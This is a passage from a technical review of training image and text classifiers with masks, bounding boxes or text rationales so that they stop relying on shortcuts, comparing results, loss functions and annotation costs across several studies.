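| Ordinary ResNet-50, no boxes | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, energy loss on input pixels | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
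| Ordinary ResNet-50, energy loss on final layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

Under the usual definition, the B-cos network's worst-group accuracy rose by only 3.2 percentage points with the energy loss, from 37.2% to 40.4%, and did not improve with the L1 loss.

When Rao and colleagues applied the loss to the last layer of image features, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on the worse of the two groups rose by 16.5 points. Applying the loss to the input pixels instead lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land. At least for this kind of network, where the loss is applied can therefore matter more than which loss is used.

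These averages are rough. Each guided result averages four runs, with two random seeds for each of two random choices of annotated images. For the final-layer ResNet-50, the standard deviations are 7.0 points for landbirds on water and 5.5 for waterbirds on land. Two choices of images are too few to tell how much the results depend on which images have boxes.

Rao and colleagues also used the same boxes to train networks to classify the background as land or water, treating everything outside the box as relevant. For the B-cos network with the energy loss, accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. For the ordinary ResNet-50 with the loss on the input pixels, overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.1%.

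They didn't repeat the Waterbirds-100 experiment with boxes on more of the images, so the remaining errors could come from having too few boxes or from a limit on what the loss can achieve with any number of them. These two causes call for different remedies. The VOC results don't show which is responsible, because the nearly equal results there with 10% and 100% of the images annotated are for attribution maps.

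### Three masked images per class

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned seven vision transformers (ViTs), networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from small patches of an image. All seven had already learned to classify ImageNet. The fine-tuning used 1,500 training images with outlines of the objects, three from each of 500 classes, and another 414 images for validation. The training images are about 0.1% of ImageNet.

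Every image in every fine-tuning batch of eight had a mask, whereas Rao and colleagues mixed annotated images with unannotated ones. The annotated images made up only 0.1% of the original dataset but all of the fine-tuning data, so the mask terms contributed to every update.

Their attribution map is called a relevance map. In each attention layer, they multiply the attention weights **A** by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, set negative values to zero, and average over the layer's parallel attention units, known as heads. They then combine the layers in order, starting from the identity matrix:

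$$
\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R
$$

One row of the final matrix gives the relevance of each patch to the classification. Call this map r, and let S be a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. With the weights that Chefer and colleagues used for every network, the loss is

$$
L = 1.6\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(r\odot(1-S),\,0\big) + 0.24\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(r\odot S,\,1\big) + 0.2\;\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,\hat{c}\big)
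$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the network's output and ĉ is the class that it already predicts. The background term pushes relevance outside the object towards zero, much as the 2017 penalty does with gradients. The foreground term raises relevance across the object. The confidence term makes the network surer of its current prediction, which keeps it close to its original behaviour and doesn't require a label.

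The gains were largest on photographs unlike those in ImageNet. Averaged over the seven networks, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. It rose by only 0.9 points on sketches, which often have no background to ignore, and fell by 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet validation images. Outlines from another model worked about as well as human ones.

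Chefer and colleagues removed one term at a time to see which mattered. With all the terms, fine-tuning raised the ImageNet-A accuracy of ViT-B, a medium-sized network, from 16.0% to 24.1%. Accuracy was still 24.1% without the foreground term, but only 19.1% without the background term and 17.9% without the confidence term. Training the model to ignore the background therefore helped more than training it to use the object. The researchers never removed both mask terms together, so some of the gain could come from fine-tuning on these images with the confidence term alone.

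Relevance maps also improved, but the size of that improvement didn't predict the gain in accuracy. For ViT-B, the overlap between the maps and object outlines rose by 7.5 points, and accuracy on ImageNet-A by 8.1. For the largest AugReg network, a ViT trained with heavy data augmentation, overlap rose by 17.4 points and accuracy by 7.4.

### Classes without masks

Chefer and colleagues found that mask supervision also helped on the half of ImageNet's classes that had no masks. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B improved by 8.1 points on both groups, from 14.8% to 22.9% on classes with masks and from 17.2% to 25.3% on classes without them. Across the three medium-sized networks they tested this way, the average gain was 6.2 points on classes with masks and 6.9 on classes without them.

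The networks seem to have learned to rely less on backgrounds in general, which would explain why a few masks helped so much. A network cannot learn from other classes to ignore a shortcut that affects only one class, such as the coloured patches beside harmless skin lesions.

Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on classes without masks. On ordinary validation images, the accuracy of ViT-B stayed at 82.0% for classes with masks but fell from 81.0% to 78.6% for the others. The effect also varied widely between classes. Accuracy often improved for small objects but often fell for objects that people recognise partly from their surroundings. Pool tables were among the worst affected, because the photographs tended to show other objects in front of them.

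An appendix reports tests of ViT-B with different numbers of masks. Masks for three images in each of 500 classes were enough to reach the maximum gain in robustness, and using two images per class, or considerably fewer classes, reduced the gain only slightly. The choice of classes mattered little. In three runs with different random sets of 500 classes, accuracy on ImageNet-A averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Fewer than 1,500 masks would probably have been enough for this purpose.

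### The gradient penalty on the same 1,500 images

Chefer and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the networks with the 2017 gradient penalty, using the same images and human outlines. These are the results on ImageNet-A:

| Network | Before fine-tuning | Gradient penalty | Relevance-map method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 16.0% | 18.9% | 24.1% |
| AugReg, small | 13.0% | 13.7% | 18.2% |
| AugReg, medium | 23.9% | 26.8% | 31.3% |
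| DeiT, small | 8.3% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| DeiT, medium | 12.9% | 14.8% | 17.2% |

DeiT is a family of ViTs whose training recipe needs less data. The penalty helped every network, but with the same 1,500 masks, its average gain was only about a third of the other loss's. The number of masks needed therefore depends partly on the method.

Several differences between the methods could explain the gap. The penalty acts on input gradients, which are less stable in transformers than in convolutional networks. Chefer and colleagues had to tune it separately for each network and found it hard to make the background term converge. They also paired it with the true labels, as Ross and colleagues had done, instead of the confidence term. When they used the true labels in their own method, ViT-B fell from 24.1% to 21.5%, half of the gap to the penalty. The medium DeiT didn't change, so the choice of label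 term can't explain the whole gap.

The comparison also isn't entirely even, because Chefer and colleagues chose learning rates for their own method that allowed a small loss of accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-B's accuracy on the validation images fell from 81.5% to 80.3% with their method, but rose to 81.9% with the penalty. Part of the difference in robustness may reflect how much ordinary accuracy each method gave up.

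### Medical images

More masks don't help if the explanation loss doesn't change what the network uses. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, an older convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, for their skin-lesion experiment. The loss halved attribution on the coloured patches, but another of their tests suggests that the network still relied on the patches.

The two test sets contained the same malignant lesions, but the harmless lesions had patches in only one set. A network that uses the patches should do better when they are present. The network trained without the penalty had an accuracy of 93.0% on the set with patches and 88.4% on the other. The network trained with the penalty had 94.2% and 88.1%, so the gap grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points. The sets contain different photographs of harmless lesions, which may explain some of the gap but does not obviously explain why it grew.

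In the more recent *SpurCon* (2026), annotators record only whether an image contains a misleading cue, without drawing a mask to show where it is. They label ten images for each combination of class and cue presence, or 40 images for two classes and one cue. The method then estimates the cue labels of all the other training images and uses them to train a classifier that depends less on the cue.

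The estimates had an AUC of 97.3% on CheXpert (chest X-rays), 95.4% on Waterbirds and 80.9% on ISIC 2020 (skin-lesion photographs). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the cue scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%. Labelling more than ten images per group made only a marginal difference. The classifier outperformed the baseline even when 20% of the human labels were wrong.

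These 40 labels aren't directly comparable with 40 masks because *SpurCon* needs examples from every group, including those in which the cue is misleading. Waterbirds-100 has no such training images, so there would be no counterexamples to label. Boxes still work there because they mark the bird without requiring a counterexample. Where a dataset does contain counterexamples, yes-or-no labels may be a more efficient use of a small annotation budget.

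### What pretraining may change

A network can learn from very few masks even without pretraining. Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from random weights on Decoy MNIST and its clothing counterpart, varying the number of randomly chosen corrections. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen corrections out of 60,000 training images. The counterexample method, which adds a copy of each corrected image with the marked pixels randomized, needed considerably more.

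The difference between the two methods makes sense given how each is weighted. A counterexample enters the ordinary classification loss with the same weight as any other image, so a few dozen among 60,000 have little influence. The penalty has its own weight, which the developer can set as high as they like. The decoy's fixed positions probably help too.

Pretraining could still reduce the number of masks needed. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has separate features for feathers and for water, so fine-tuning may only have to change how much weight each one gets, whereas a network that starts from random weights also has to learn the features. The transfer to classes without masks fits this account, but Chefer and colleagues didn't test it directly by comparing pretrained networks with ones trained from scratch, because they considered training such large networks from scratch too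 expensive.

The structure of the last layer offers a more specific reason. An ordinary ResNet-50 produces a list of features h<sub>p</sub> at each of P positions in the image, and its score for a class is

$$
\text{score} = b + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w\cdot h_p
$$

where the weights w and the constant b are the same for every image. The contribution of position p is w·h<sub>p</sub>/P. If a box on one photograph reduces the contribution of a patch of water by changing w, it does the same for any patch with similar features in any other photograph. This resembles the linear model in which a single mask was enough, except that a useful feature may occur in both the bird and the background.

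The Waterbirds-100 results for the ordinary ResNet-50 support this explanation, since guidance worked much better at the final layer than at the input. The B-cos network showed no such advantage. Rao and colleagues suggest another reason for the weak input-level results of ordinary networks: their pixel-level attribution maps are noisy and therefore hard to optimise. Both explanations could be true, and no experiment has distinguished between them.

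Fine-tuning also changes the balance between the loss terms. A network that already fits its labels has a very small cross-entropy, so a mask term of ordinary size can overwhelm it. Friedrich and colleagues had similar difficulties when they switched on a mask loss in networks that had already learned a shortcut, because the two terms differed greatly in size. When Chefer and colleagues removed the confidence term, the accuracy of ViT-B on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 81.5% to 77.8%. Very small learning rates may help preserve what the network has already learned. Chefer and colleagues used rates below 0.00001, but they didn't test how the learning rate affects the number of masks required.

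Pretraining can also make the task harder, because the network may learn shortcuts from the pretraining data. Chefer and colleagues give the example of a pretrained network that classified a lemon as a golf ball because of the grass behind it. Mask supervision then has to correct a shortcut learned from more than a million images.

A direct test would be to train the same network on the same masks with and without pretraining, vary the number of masks, and measure accuracy on images where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It would also have to hold constant the weight of the mask term and the number of masked images per batch. Rao and colleagues raised the weight 100-fold, and Chefer and colleagues filled every batch with masked images. Either choice could make a small number of masks more effective even without pretraining.

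## What a mask or a text rationale costs, and what the same time buys otherwise

At the annotation speeds papers usually quote, one person could draw boxes around the objects in the VOC experiment's 25 photographs in about 16 minutes, or outline them exactly in about 100 minutes. In text, marking the reasons for a label typically doubles the time per example. The same time could instead go to labelling more examples, which can work well only if some of them contradict the shortcut.

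### Where the image timings come from

Most estimates are based on *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015), which assumed that an annotator needs one second to decide whether a class appears in a photograph, or 20 seconds for all 20 VOC classes. The average VOC 2012 photograph contains 1.5 classes and 2.8 objects. For full masks, the paper allowed one second for each absent class and 79 seconds to outline each object.

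The figure of 79 seconds per outline comes from *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), which reports over 22 hours of work per 1,000 outlines. *Budget-aware Semi-Supervised Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (Bellver, Salvador and colleagues, 2019) later used the same formula for boxes, with seven seconds per box.

| Annotation | Calculation for an average image | Time |
|---|---|---|
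| Class labels | 20 × 1 s | 20.0 s |
| One point per class | 18.5 × 1 s + 1.5 × 2.4 s | 22.1 s |
| One squiggle per class | 18.5 × 1 s + 1.5 × 10.9 s | 34.9 s |
| Box around every object | 18.5 × 1 s + 2.8 × 7 s | 38.1 s |
| Outline of every object | 18.5 × 1 s + 2.8 × 79 s | 239.7 s |

The seven-second figure comes from *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017). Annotators usually draw a box by dragging a rectangle between two corners, which often lie outside the object and need several adjustments. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead asked them to click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points. The method took an average of 7.4 seconds per box when used on a much larger scale in *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018).

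### What these times leave out

The 79 seconds cover drawing the outline but not checking or redrawing it. On COCO, only about one in three workers passed the training task. Three to five other workers judged each outline, and workers outlined rejected objects again.

Before anyone drew an outline, finding the objects in COCO's 328,000 photographs took about 30,000 hours, or about 330 seconds per photograph. That is more than the entire VOC estimate for full masks. Eight workers looked for object categories in each photograph, and eight marked the individual objects. COCO photographs contain more objects, but much of the difference comes from having several people repeat the same work.

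Estimates for boxes depend just as much on what they include. With the older drawing method, drawing a box took a median of 25.5 seconds and checking it took another 9.0. Including boxes that had to be redrawn raised the median to 55 seconds and the mean to 117. By the mean, a box takes longer than a COCO outline, but only because the outline figure excludes checking.

The seven-second figure also assumes trained annotators. Papadopoulos and colleagues required annotators to pass a test, gave them batches of ten images containing the same kind of object, and hid a test image in each batch. The Open Images training included 800 practice boxes, which would take 1.6 hours at 7.4 seconds each. For a project that needs only 25 boxed photographs, the training could take longer than the annotation.

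Even class labels can take longer than the standard estimate. In *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), crowd workers who labelled COCO photographs in 2022 took a median of 12.1 minutes per batch of 20, or 36 seconds per photograph. The researchers paid $2 per batch and rejected 8.8% of batches. With Amazon's fee, each photograph cost 12 cents.

None of these figures includes the time needed to find a shortcut. They also measure how long it takes to mark objects, so they fit "use only this" masks better than "ignore this" masks. A coloured patch beside a skin lesion is probably about as quick to box as any other object, but a shortcut spread across the whole background could take much longer to mark.

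### What ten hours buys

In ten hours, an annotator can label 1,800 VOC photographs by class, draw boxes on 945, or fully mask 150. The box and mask totals include time spent on class labels, but someone adding masks to an existing classifier usually has those labels already. Without that time, the annotator can box about 1,840 photographs or fully mask 163, so boxes cover about 11 times as many photographs as masks, instead of six.

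Existing labels would cut the time for the 25 photographs in the VOC experiment from 16 minutes to about eight. But drawing boxes on validation images would add 10.6 hours per thousand images at Bellver and colleagues' figure of 38.1 seconds each, so boxing images for tuning could easily take longer than boxing them for training. Outlining the 1,500 ImageNet photographs that Chefer and colleagues used to fine-tune vision transformers would take about 33 hours at 79 seconds each, assuming one object per photograph.

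At the 2022 crowd wage of $9.92 an hour, ten hours of annotation costs about $99 before fees, which works out to 66 cents per photograph if each is fully masked, or 10 cents if each is boxed. Experts cost much more. An outline that takes 79 seconds would cost 22 cents from a crowd worker but $3.29 from a doctor paid, say, $150 an hour, even if the doctor worked just as quickly.

Good measurements of how long medical experts take are harder to find. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning-Based Segmentation Models*, asked ten annotation companies for quotes. A box cost 8.5% as much as a precise outline, close to the 8.9% implied by times of seven seconds for a box and 79 seconds for an outline. A rough polygon cost 30% as much. They applied these ratios to liver CT scans and brain tumour MRI scans as well as to everyday photographs,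 so for medical work the ratios are assumptions based on commercial prices and don't establish how long a radiologist takes.

Non-experts may be able to draw some medical masks. Recognising the border of a lesion takes training, but almost anyone can mark coloured patches once a doctor has confirmed that they are irrelevant. The doctor then spends time mostly on finding such shortcuts.

Comparisons of ways to use a fixed amount of annotation time have had mixed results for networks that outline objects. In *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019), 8.13 hours was enough to label either 1,325 photographs with points or 122 with full masks, and the points gave better results. Bellver and colleagues found that a few full masks were better than many weak labels, provided that a network trained on those masks then annotated the remaining photographs. These networks have to produce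 masks themselves, so precision probably matters more for them than in explanation supervision, where a mask only has to mark what the classifier should use or ignore.

### Marking reasons in text

The text counterpart of a mask is a rationale, the words that an annotator marks as the reason for a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed four people on film reviews: two paid students and two of the authors. Each person labelled 50 reviews as positive or negative, marked rationales in another 50 with the label provided, and did both jobs on a third set of 50. These are the times per kilobyte of text, or roughly 170 words:

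| Annotator | Label only | Label and rationales | Ratio | Rationales per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 15 s | 24 s | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Second student | 7 s | 30 s | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| First author | 9 s | 17 s | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Second author | 25 s | 61 s | 2.4 | 11.4 |

The second student's ratio is as high as 4.5 mainly because this student labelled reviews more than twice as fast as the first. The two students took similar amounts of time to do both jobs, and the second marked twice as many rationales. The guidelines told annotators they didn't need to mark everything, but people still differed greatly in how thorough they were.

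Zaidan and colleagues explain the modest added time for the other three by noting that annotators already have to read a review and find some evidence before they can label it, so marking the evidence is the only extra step. All four people spent less time doing both tasks together than doing them separately, although the second author saved only about 4%.

The first student took practically as long to mark rationales when the label was provided as to choose the label and mark rationales together. Adding rationales to a labelled dataset can therefore mean that annotators read the same text twice. If a project will need rationales, collecting them along with the labels takes less time.

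Zaidan and colleagues expected rationales to add less time on more local tasks, such as finding names or relations between them, because each decision would need fewer rationales. Lee, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *LEAN-LIFE*, built an annotation tool for such tasks and found that explanations still doubled the time per example. Their interface may be part of the reason. After choosing a label, annotators either selected at least one helpful phrase in a pop-up window or wrote an explanation in a form that a program could parse, and writing usually takes longer than highlighting.

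With short texts, labelling and marking a rationale together saves less reading. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) timed crowd workers on 200 short film reviews from SST, a standard dataset in which most examples are a single sentence. Workers took 140.6 seconds to label a review, 110.3 seconds to mark a rationale when they already had the label, and 263.1 seconds to do both. The combined task again took 1.9 times as long as labelling alone, but this time it was slightly longer than the two separate tasks added together.

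The absolute times are surprisingly long. The four people in the 2007 study labelled reviews of several kilobytes in an average of 28 to 104 seconds, while these workers apparently needed more than two minutes for a sentence. Joshi and colleagues aimed to pay at least $16 an hour and offered 25 cents per label, which implies that they expected each label to take about 56 seconds. The measured times may include periods when workers left the page open while doing something else, or they may be the sum for the three workers who annotated each review. If the times for all three tasks are overstated by the same factor, only the ratios between them are useful.

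### Are masks worth more than extra labels?

A mask is worth drawing if it improves the model more than the labels an annotator could produce in the same time. In a VOC photograph that already has labels, drawing a box around every object takes about as long as labelling one new photograph, and outlining every object takes as long as labelling 11. With only two classes, a label takes about a second and a box takes seven, so a box has to improve the model at least as much as seven labels would. These comparisons assume that new photographs are free.

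On Toy Color, each masked image replaced about 100 labelled ones, easily enough to justify the time spent drawing a box. On Tao and Shokri's drawings of foxes and cats, however, the gradient penalty did no better with 50 labelled and boxed drawings than labels alone did with 100 drawings. At these rates, the 50 would take about 400 seconds to label and box, while the 100 would take only 100 seconds to label. Tao and Shokri's two-stage method did much better with the 50 boxed drawings, but they didn't test labels alone on 400 drawings, which would take the same 400 seconds, so it's unclear which would be the better use of the time.

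In text, Zaidan and colleagues found a clear benefit when the number of reviews was the same. They trained a linear classifier and, for each marked phrase, made a copy of the review without it. The classifier then had to be less confident about the copy than about the original. If x<sub>i</sub> is a review, v<sub>ij</sub> is the copy without phrase j, and y<sub>i</sub> is +1 or −1, the added constraint on the weights w is

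$$
y_i\, w\cdot(x_i - v_{ij}) \;\ge\; \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij}), \qquad \xi_{ij}\ge 0
$$

where μ is the required drop in confidence and ξ<sub>ij</sub> lets the classifier fall short of it at a cost. With the largest training set, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. But they also roughly doubled the annotation time, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary classifier twice as many reviews.

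*LEAN-LIFE* compares labels alone with labels plus explanations at equal annotation time, giving the label-only model twice as many labelled examples. The model with explanations still did better on relation extraction, restaurant reviews and finding names in laptop reviews. Lee and colleagues report F1 gains of more than 5 to 10 points.

However, their method uses explanations to label new text automatically. If an annotator explains that "caused by" appears between two terms, the system finds similar sentences and gives them the same label. This produces extra training data from unlabelled text, which the label-only model didn't use. The result is good evidence that explanations can save time, but not that a gradient penalty would.

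### Labels and rationales at equal time in *ER-Test*

*ER-Test* comes closer to the question because it trains a language model on rationales directly. Each word's attribution is its input multiplied by the gradient, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a text of n words, the loss is

$$
L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\hat r_t - r_t\right|
$$

where r̂<sub>t</sub> is the attribution of word t, and r<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the annotator marked it and 0 otherwise. Unlike the 2017 penalty, this loss also raises attribution on the relevant words.

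Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled reviews and considered three ways to use additional annotation time: labelling new reviews, adding rationales to the original ones, or labelling new reviews and adding rationales to them. They used the times from the 200-review study to calculate how many examples could be annotated in a given period. Ten minutes was enough for four labels or five rationales, and 24 hours was enough for 615 labels or 783 rationales.

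On reviews from other sources, half an hour of annotating rationales, which covered 16 reviews, gave about the same average performance as 24 hours of labeling. Labeling generally took at least 24 hours to produce a noticeable gain, but then overtook rationales. Another test used IMDb film reviews along with versions edited to change their meaning. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which the model classified both the original and its edited versions correctly, which was 71.8% with no extra annotation.

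| Extra annotation time | New labels | Rationales only | New labels with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| 30 minutes | 68.7% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| 5 hours | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that rationales are the better choice for small budgets and labels for large ones, but the evidence for small budgets is weak. Each result is the average of three runs, and most of the standard deviations are between 2 and 12 points. Adding four correct labels to a set of 1,000 was followed by a drop of almost four points, which is probably chance, so the two-point gain from five rationales could easily be chance too.

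The 48-hour result for rationales adds nothing either, because it is identical to the 24-hour result, down to the standard deviation. Forty-eight hours would have been enough to write more than 1,500 rationales, but there were only 1,000 reviews to annotate. The most convincing part of the comparison is that two days of labeling new examples helped, and labeling new examples with rationales did at least as well on this test with only about half as many examples.

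### How many rationales, and on which examples?

In a separate experiment, Joshi and colleagues used all of the roughly 6,900 labelled SST training reviews and added rationales to 5%, 15%, 50% or all of them. Five percent is about 350 reviews, which would take nearly 11 hours at their measured rate.

They compared five ways to choose the reviews. One was random choice. Two used a model trained without rationales and picked the reviews where it gave the correct label the lowest or the highest probability. The other two used that model's attributions, picking reviews whose most important words had the lowest or highest average scores. A low average means that no word stands out. This was the best rule overall on reviews from other sources:

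| Reviews with rationales | How chosen | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| 5% | Random | 94.4% | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| 5% | Low attribution | 93.9% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| 15% | Random | 94.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| 15% | Low attribution | 94.3% | 91.2% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| 50% | Random | 93.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
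| 50% | Low attribution | 93.2% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| All | – | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

With a good selection rule, 5% of the rationales gave about the same accuracy as all of them. But 15% and 50% usually did worse than 5%, and random selection at 15% did worse than no rationales at all. Joshi and colleagues don't have a convincing explanation for this. On artificial sentences designed to test skills such as handling negation, however, only the full set of rationales did better than none.

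The way Joshi and colleagues built their batches may have improved results when few examples were annotated. They made sure that at least a third of the examples in every batch of 32 had rationales, so that the rationale term wouldn't disappear from some updates. With random batches and 5% of examples annotated, a batch would have contained an average of 1.6 examples with rationales instead of about 11. The same precaution reduced the number of masks needed on Toy Color, but Joshi and colleagues didn't test its effect here.

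Choosing the hardest reviews for rationales, those where the model gave the correct label the lowest probability, was risky. When half of the reviews had rationales, this method cut accuracy on Amazon reviews to 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points. Very hard examples can include mislabeled or unusual cases, which may be poor guides to what the model should use elsewhere.

Bellver, Salvador and colleagues (2020), in *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation*, found something similar when choosing photographs to mask. They started with 100 masked photographs and added 300 more, chosen by how well the current network could outline the objects. Choosing photographs of medium difficulty gave an average precision of 29.0, compared with 27.1 for random choice, 25.2 for the easiest photographs and 24.1 for the hardest. They measured difficulty using the true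 masks, so the choice would be less accurate in practice. The network also had to outline objects rather than classify photographs.

Neither study chose examples with the aim of removing a known shortcut. An "ignore this" mask can only help remove a shortcut if it is on an example that contains the shortcut. With the 2017 penalty, the mask may also have little effect unless the model is confident about that example.

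### When more labels cannot help

More labels help a model drop a shortcut only if some of the new examples contradict it. When the shortcut agrees with the intended feature in every training example, as in Toy Color and Waterbirds-100, labels alone can't distinguish a model that uses the feature from one that uses the shortcut, however many examples there are.

Now suppose that c and s disagree in a fraction q of new examples. Labelling n of them produces an average of nq counterexamples. Ten hours buys 1,800 labels at 20 seconds each, so the number of counterexamples would be about

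- 90 if q is 5%
- two if q is 0.1%
- none if q is zero.

When counterexamples are fairly common, looking for them can be faster than drawing masks. *SpurCon* needs ten labelled images for each combination of class and cue. If 5% of the images in each of two classes contradict the shortcut, finding ten counterexamples per class means looking through about 400 images, which takes less than seven minutes at one second each. If only 0.1% do, the search takes more than five hours, and spending ten hours drawing boxes may be a better use of the time.

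When q is zero, the missing information has to come from somewhere else. A mask can provide it by marking s as irrelevant. New examples from a different source, such as photographs of waterbirds on land, can also provide it, but then most of the work is finding or taking the photographs, which the labelling times don't include.

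## Boxes and other coarse regions in place of exact outlines

A box takes about a tenth as long to draw as an exact outline, but it also includes some of the background. A box around a duck on a lake, for example, marks some of the water as relevant. The harm depends mainly on the loss. The extra background does little harm if the loss only discourages attribution outside the box, but a loss that rewards attribution spread evenly over the box trains the network to use the background too.

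### Four losses, inside and outside the box

Rao and colleagues compared four losses, adding each in turn to the ordinary classification loss. As in the energy score, M<sub>i</sub> is the mask and S<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> the positive attribution at pixel i. Dividing S<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> by its largest value in the image gives p<sub>i</sub>, which runs from 0 to 1. Dividing the full attribution, including negative values, by its largest absolute value gives a<sub>i</sub>. For an image of P pixels, the losses are

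$$
L_1 = \frac{1}{P}\sum_i \left|M_i - p_i\right|, \qquad \mathrm{PPCE} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i \log p_i
$$

$$
\mathrm{RRR^*} = \sum_i (1-M_i)\,a_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{Energy} = -\,\mathrm{EPG}
$$

The L1 loss is lowest when attribution fills the whole box and is zero elsewhere. PPCE, or per-pixel cross-entropy, also rewards filling the box but ignores pixels outside it, so it doesn't directly discourage background shortcuts. RRR\* extends the 2017 gradient penalty to any attribution method and penalizes attribution only outside the box. The energy loss, the negative of the energy score (EPG), rewards attribution anywhere inside the box.

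RRR\* also divides the attributions by their largest value, which the 2017 penalty does not do. A network can therefore lower the 2017 penalty by shrinking all of its gradients, as happened on the harder Decoy MNIST of Heo and colleagues. Shrinking every attribution equally leaves RRR\* unchanged.

For a small example, take an image of 100 pixels with a box that covers 20 of them, and suppose that the object fills half of the box. The pixels that the network uses have an attribution of 1. Any other pixels in the box have 0.01, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, and any other pixels outside it have 0. Lower values are better:

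| Pixels the network uses | L1 | PPCE | RRR\* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 0.099 | 2.30 | 0 | −1.00 |
| The whole box | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Only the background in the box | 0.099 | 2.30 | 0 | −1.00 |
| The object and 10 pixels outside the box | 0.199 | 2.30 | 10 | −0.50 |

L1 and PPCE penalise a network that uses only the object more than one that also uses the background in the box. RRR\* and the energy loss are the same for both networks, so the classification loss determines which one training favours. No loss in the table distinguishes a network that uses only the object from one that uses only the background in the box. With an exact outline, the energy loss would be −0.99 for a network that uses only the object, −0.50 for one that uses the whole box and −0.01 for one that uses only the background.

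Rao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The L1 loss gave the best IoU, which is higher when a map fills the box, and the energy loss gave the best trade-off between energy score and F1. Models trained with L1 produced smooth maps that tended to fill the box, while those trained with RRR\* or the energy loss produced sparse maps. PPCE barely changed the maps.

Some VOC test photographs also have exact outlines, so Rao and colleagues could measure how much of the attribution inside each box fell on the object. This share was higher with the energy loss than with L1 for every type of network they tested, and Sauter and colleagues found the same trend in their rerun. The energy loss doesn't itself favour the object over the rest of the box. A likely reason for the higher share is that the grass inside a horse's box looks like the grass outside it, and a convolutional network can't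 easily suppress one while still using the other.

A loss that tolerates background in the box can still be ineffective. When Sauter and colleagues applied RRR\* at the final layer, the network either did worse than the unguided one on both energy score and F1, or had a higher energy score but a lower F1.

### Boxes up to 50% larger

To test how loose a box can be, Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, and scored the results against the original boxes. If the percentage applies to each side, the largest boxes have 2.25 times the original area. An object that filled half of its original box would fill 22% of the new one.

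The B-cos network's energy score and IoU hardly changed with the energy loss, even for the largest boxes, but both got markedly worse with the L1 loss as the boxes grew. An ordinary ResNet-50 and another variant of it showed the same pattern.

Sauter and colleagues repeated the test on COCO and got similar results. Enlarging the boxes by 25% was enough to make the L1-trained network worse than the unguided one on both energy score and F1.

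Annotators can therefore probably draw boxes quickly for the energy loss, provided that the boxes contain the whole object, as enlarged boxes always do. The evidence is limited because both teams measured attribution maps and F1 on ordinary photographs, where background shortcuts usually still work. Larger boxes might do more harm on Waterbirds-100, where they would mark more of the misleading background as relevant.

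### Exact masks and boxes on 8% of VOC

If only a small fraction of the images needs annotation, exact outlines might be practical. Sauter and colleagues tested this by training a B-cos network with exact masks on 8% of the VOC training photographs, or about 200. They compared it with networks trained with boxes on either 8% or all of the photographs.

Both networks trained with boxes did somewhat better than the one trained with exact masks. Sauter and colleagues suggest that the background immediately around an object may help the network recognise it.

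That explanation is plausible, but the result is too weak to show that boxes are better. They ran each experiment once, with one type of network guided at one layer, and elsewhere they call the two kinds of annotation comparable. If they computed the energy score from boxes, as in their main experiments, the comparison was also biased towards the networks trained to put attribution inside boxes.

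Even if boxes and outlines performed equally well, boxes would be preferable because they are faster to draw. A box takes seven seconds and an outline takes 79, so the time needed to outline the objects in 8% of the photographs is enough to box the objects in about 90% of them.

Exact outlines help even less when the loss acts on the final layer. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the last feature map of an ordinary ResNet-50 is a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square. Rao and colleagues stretched this map to the size of the image before comparing it with the box. A more exact mask can't make the map finer, so tracing details such as a bird's feathers would add little.

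### How the energy score favours large boxes

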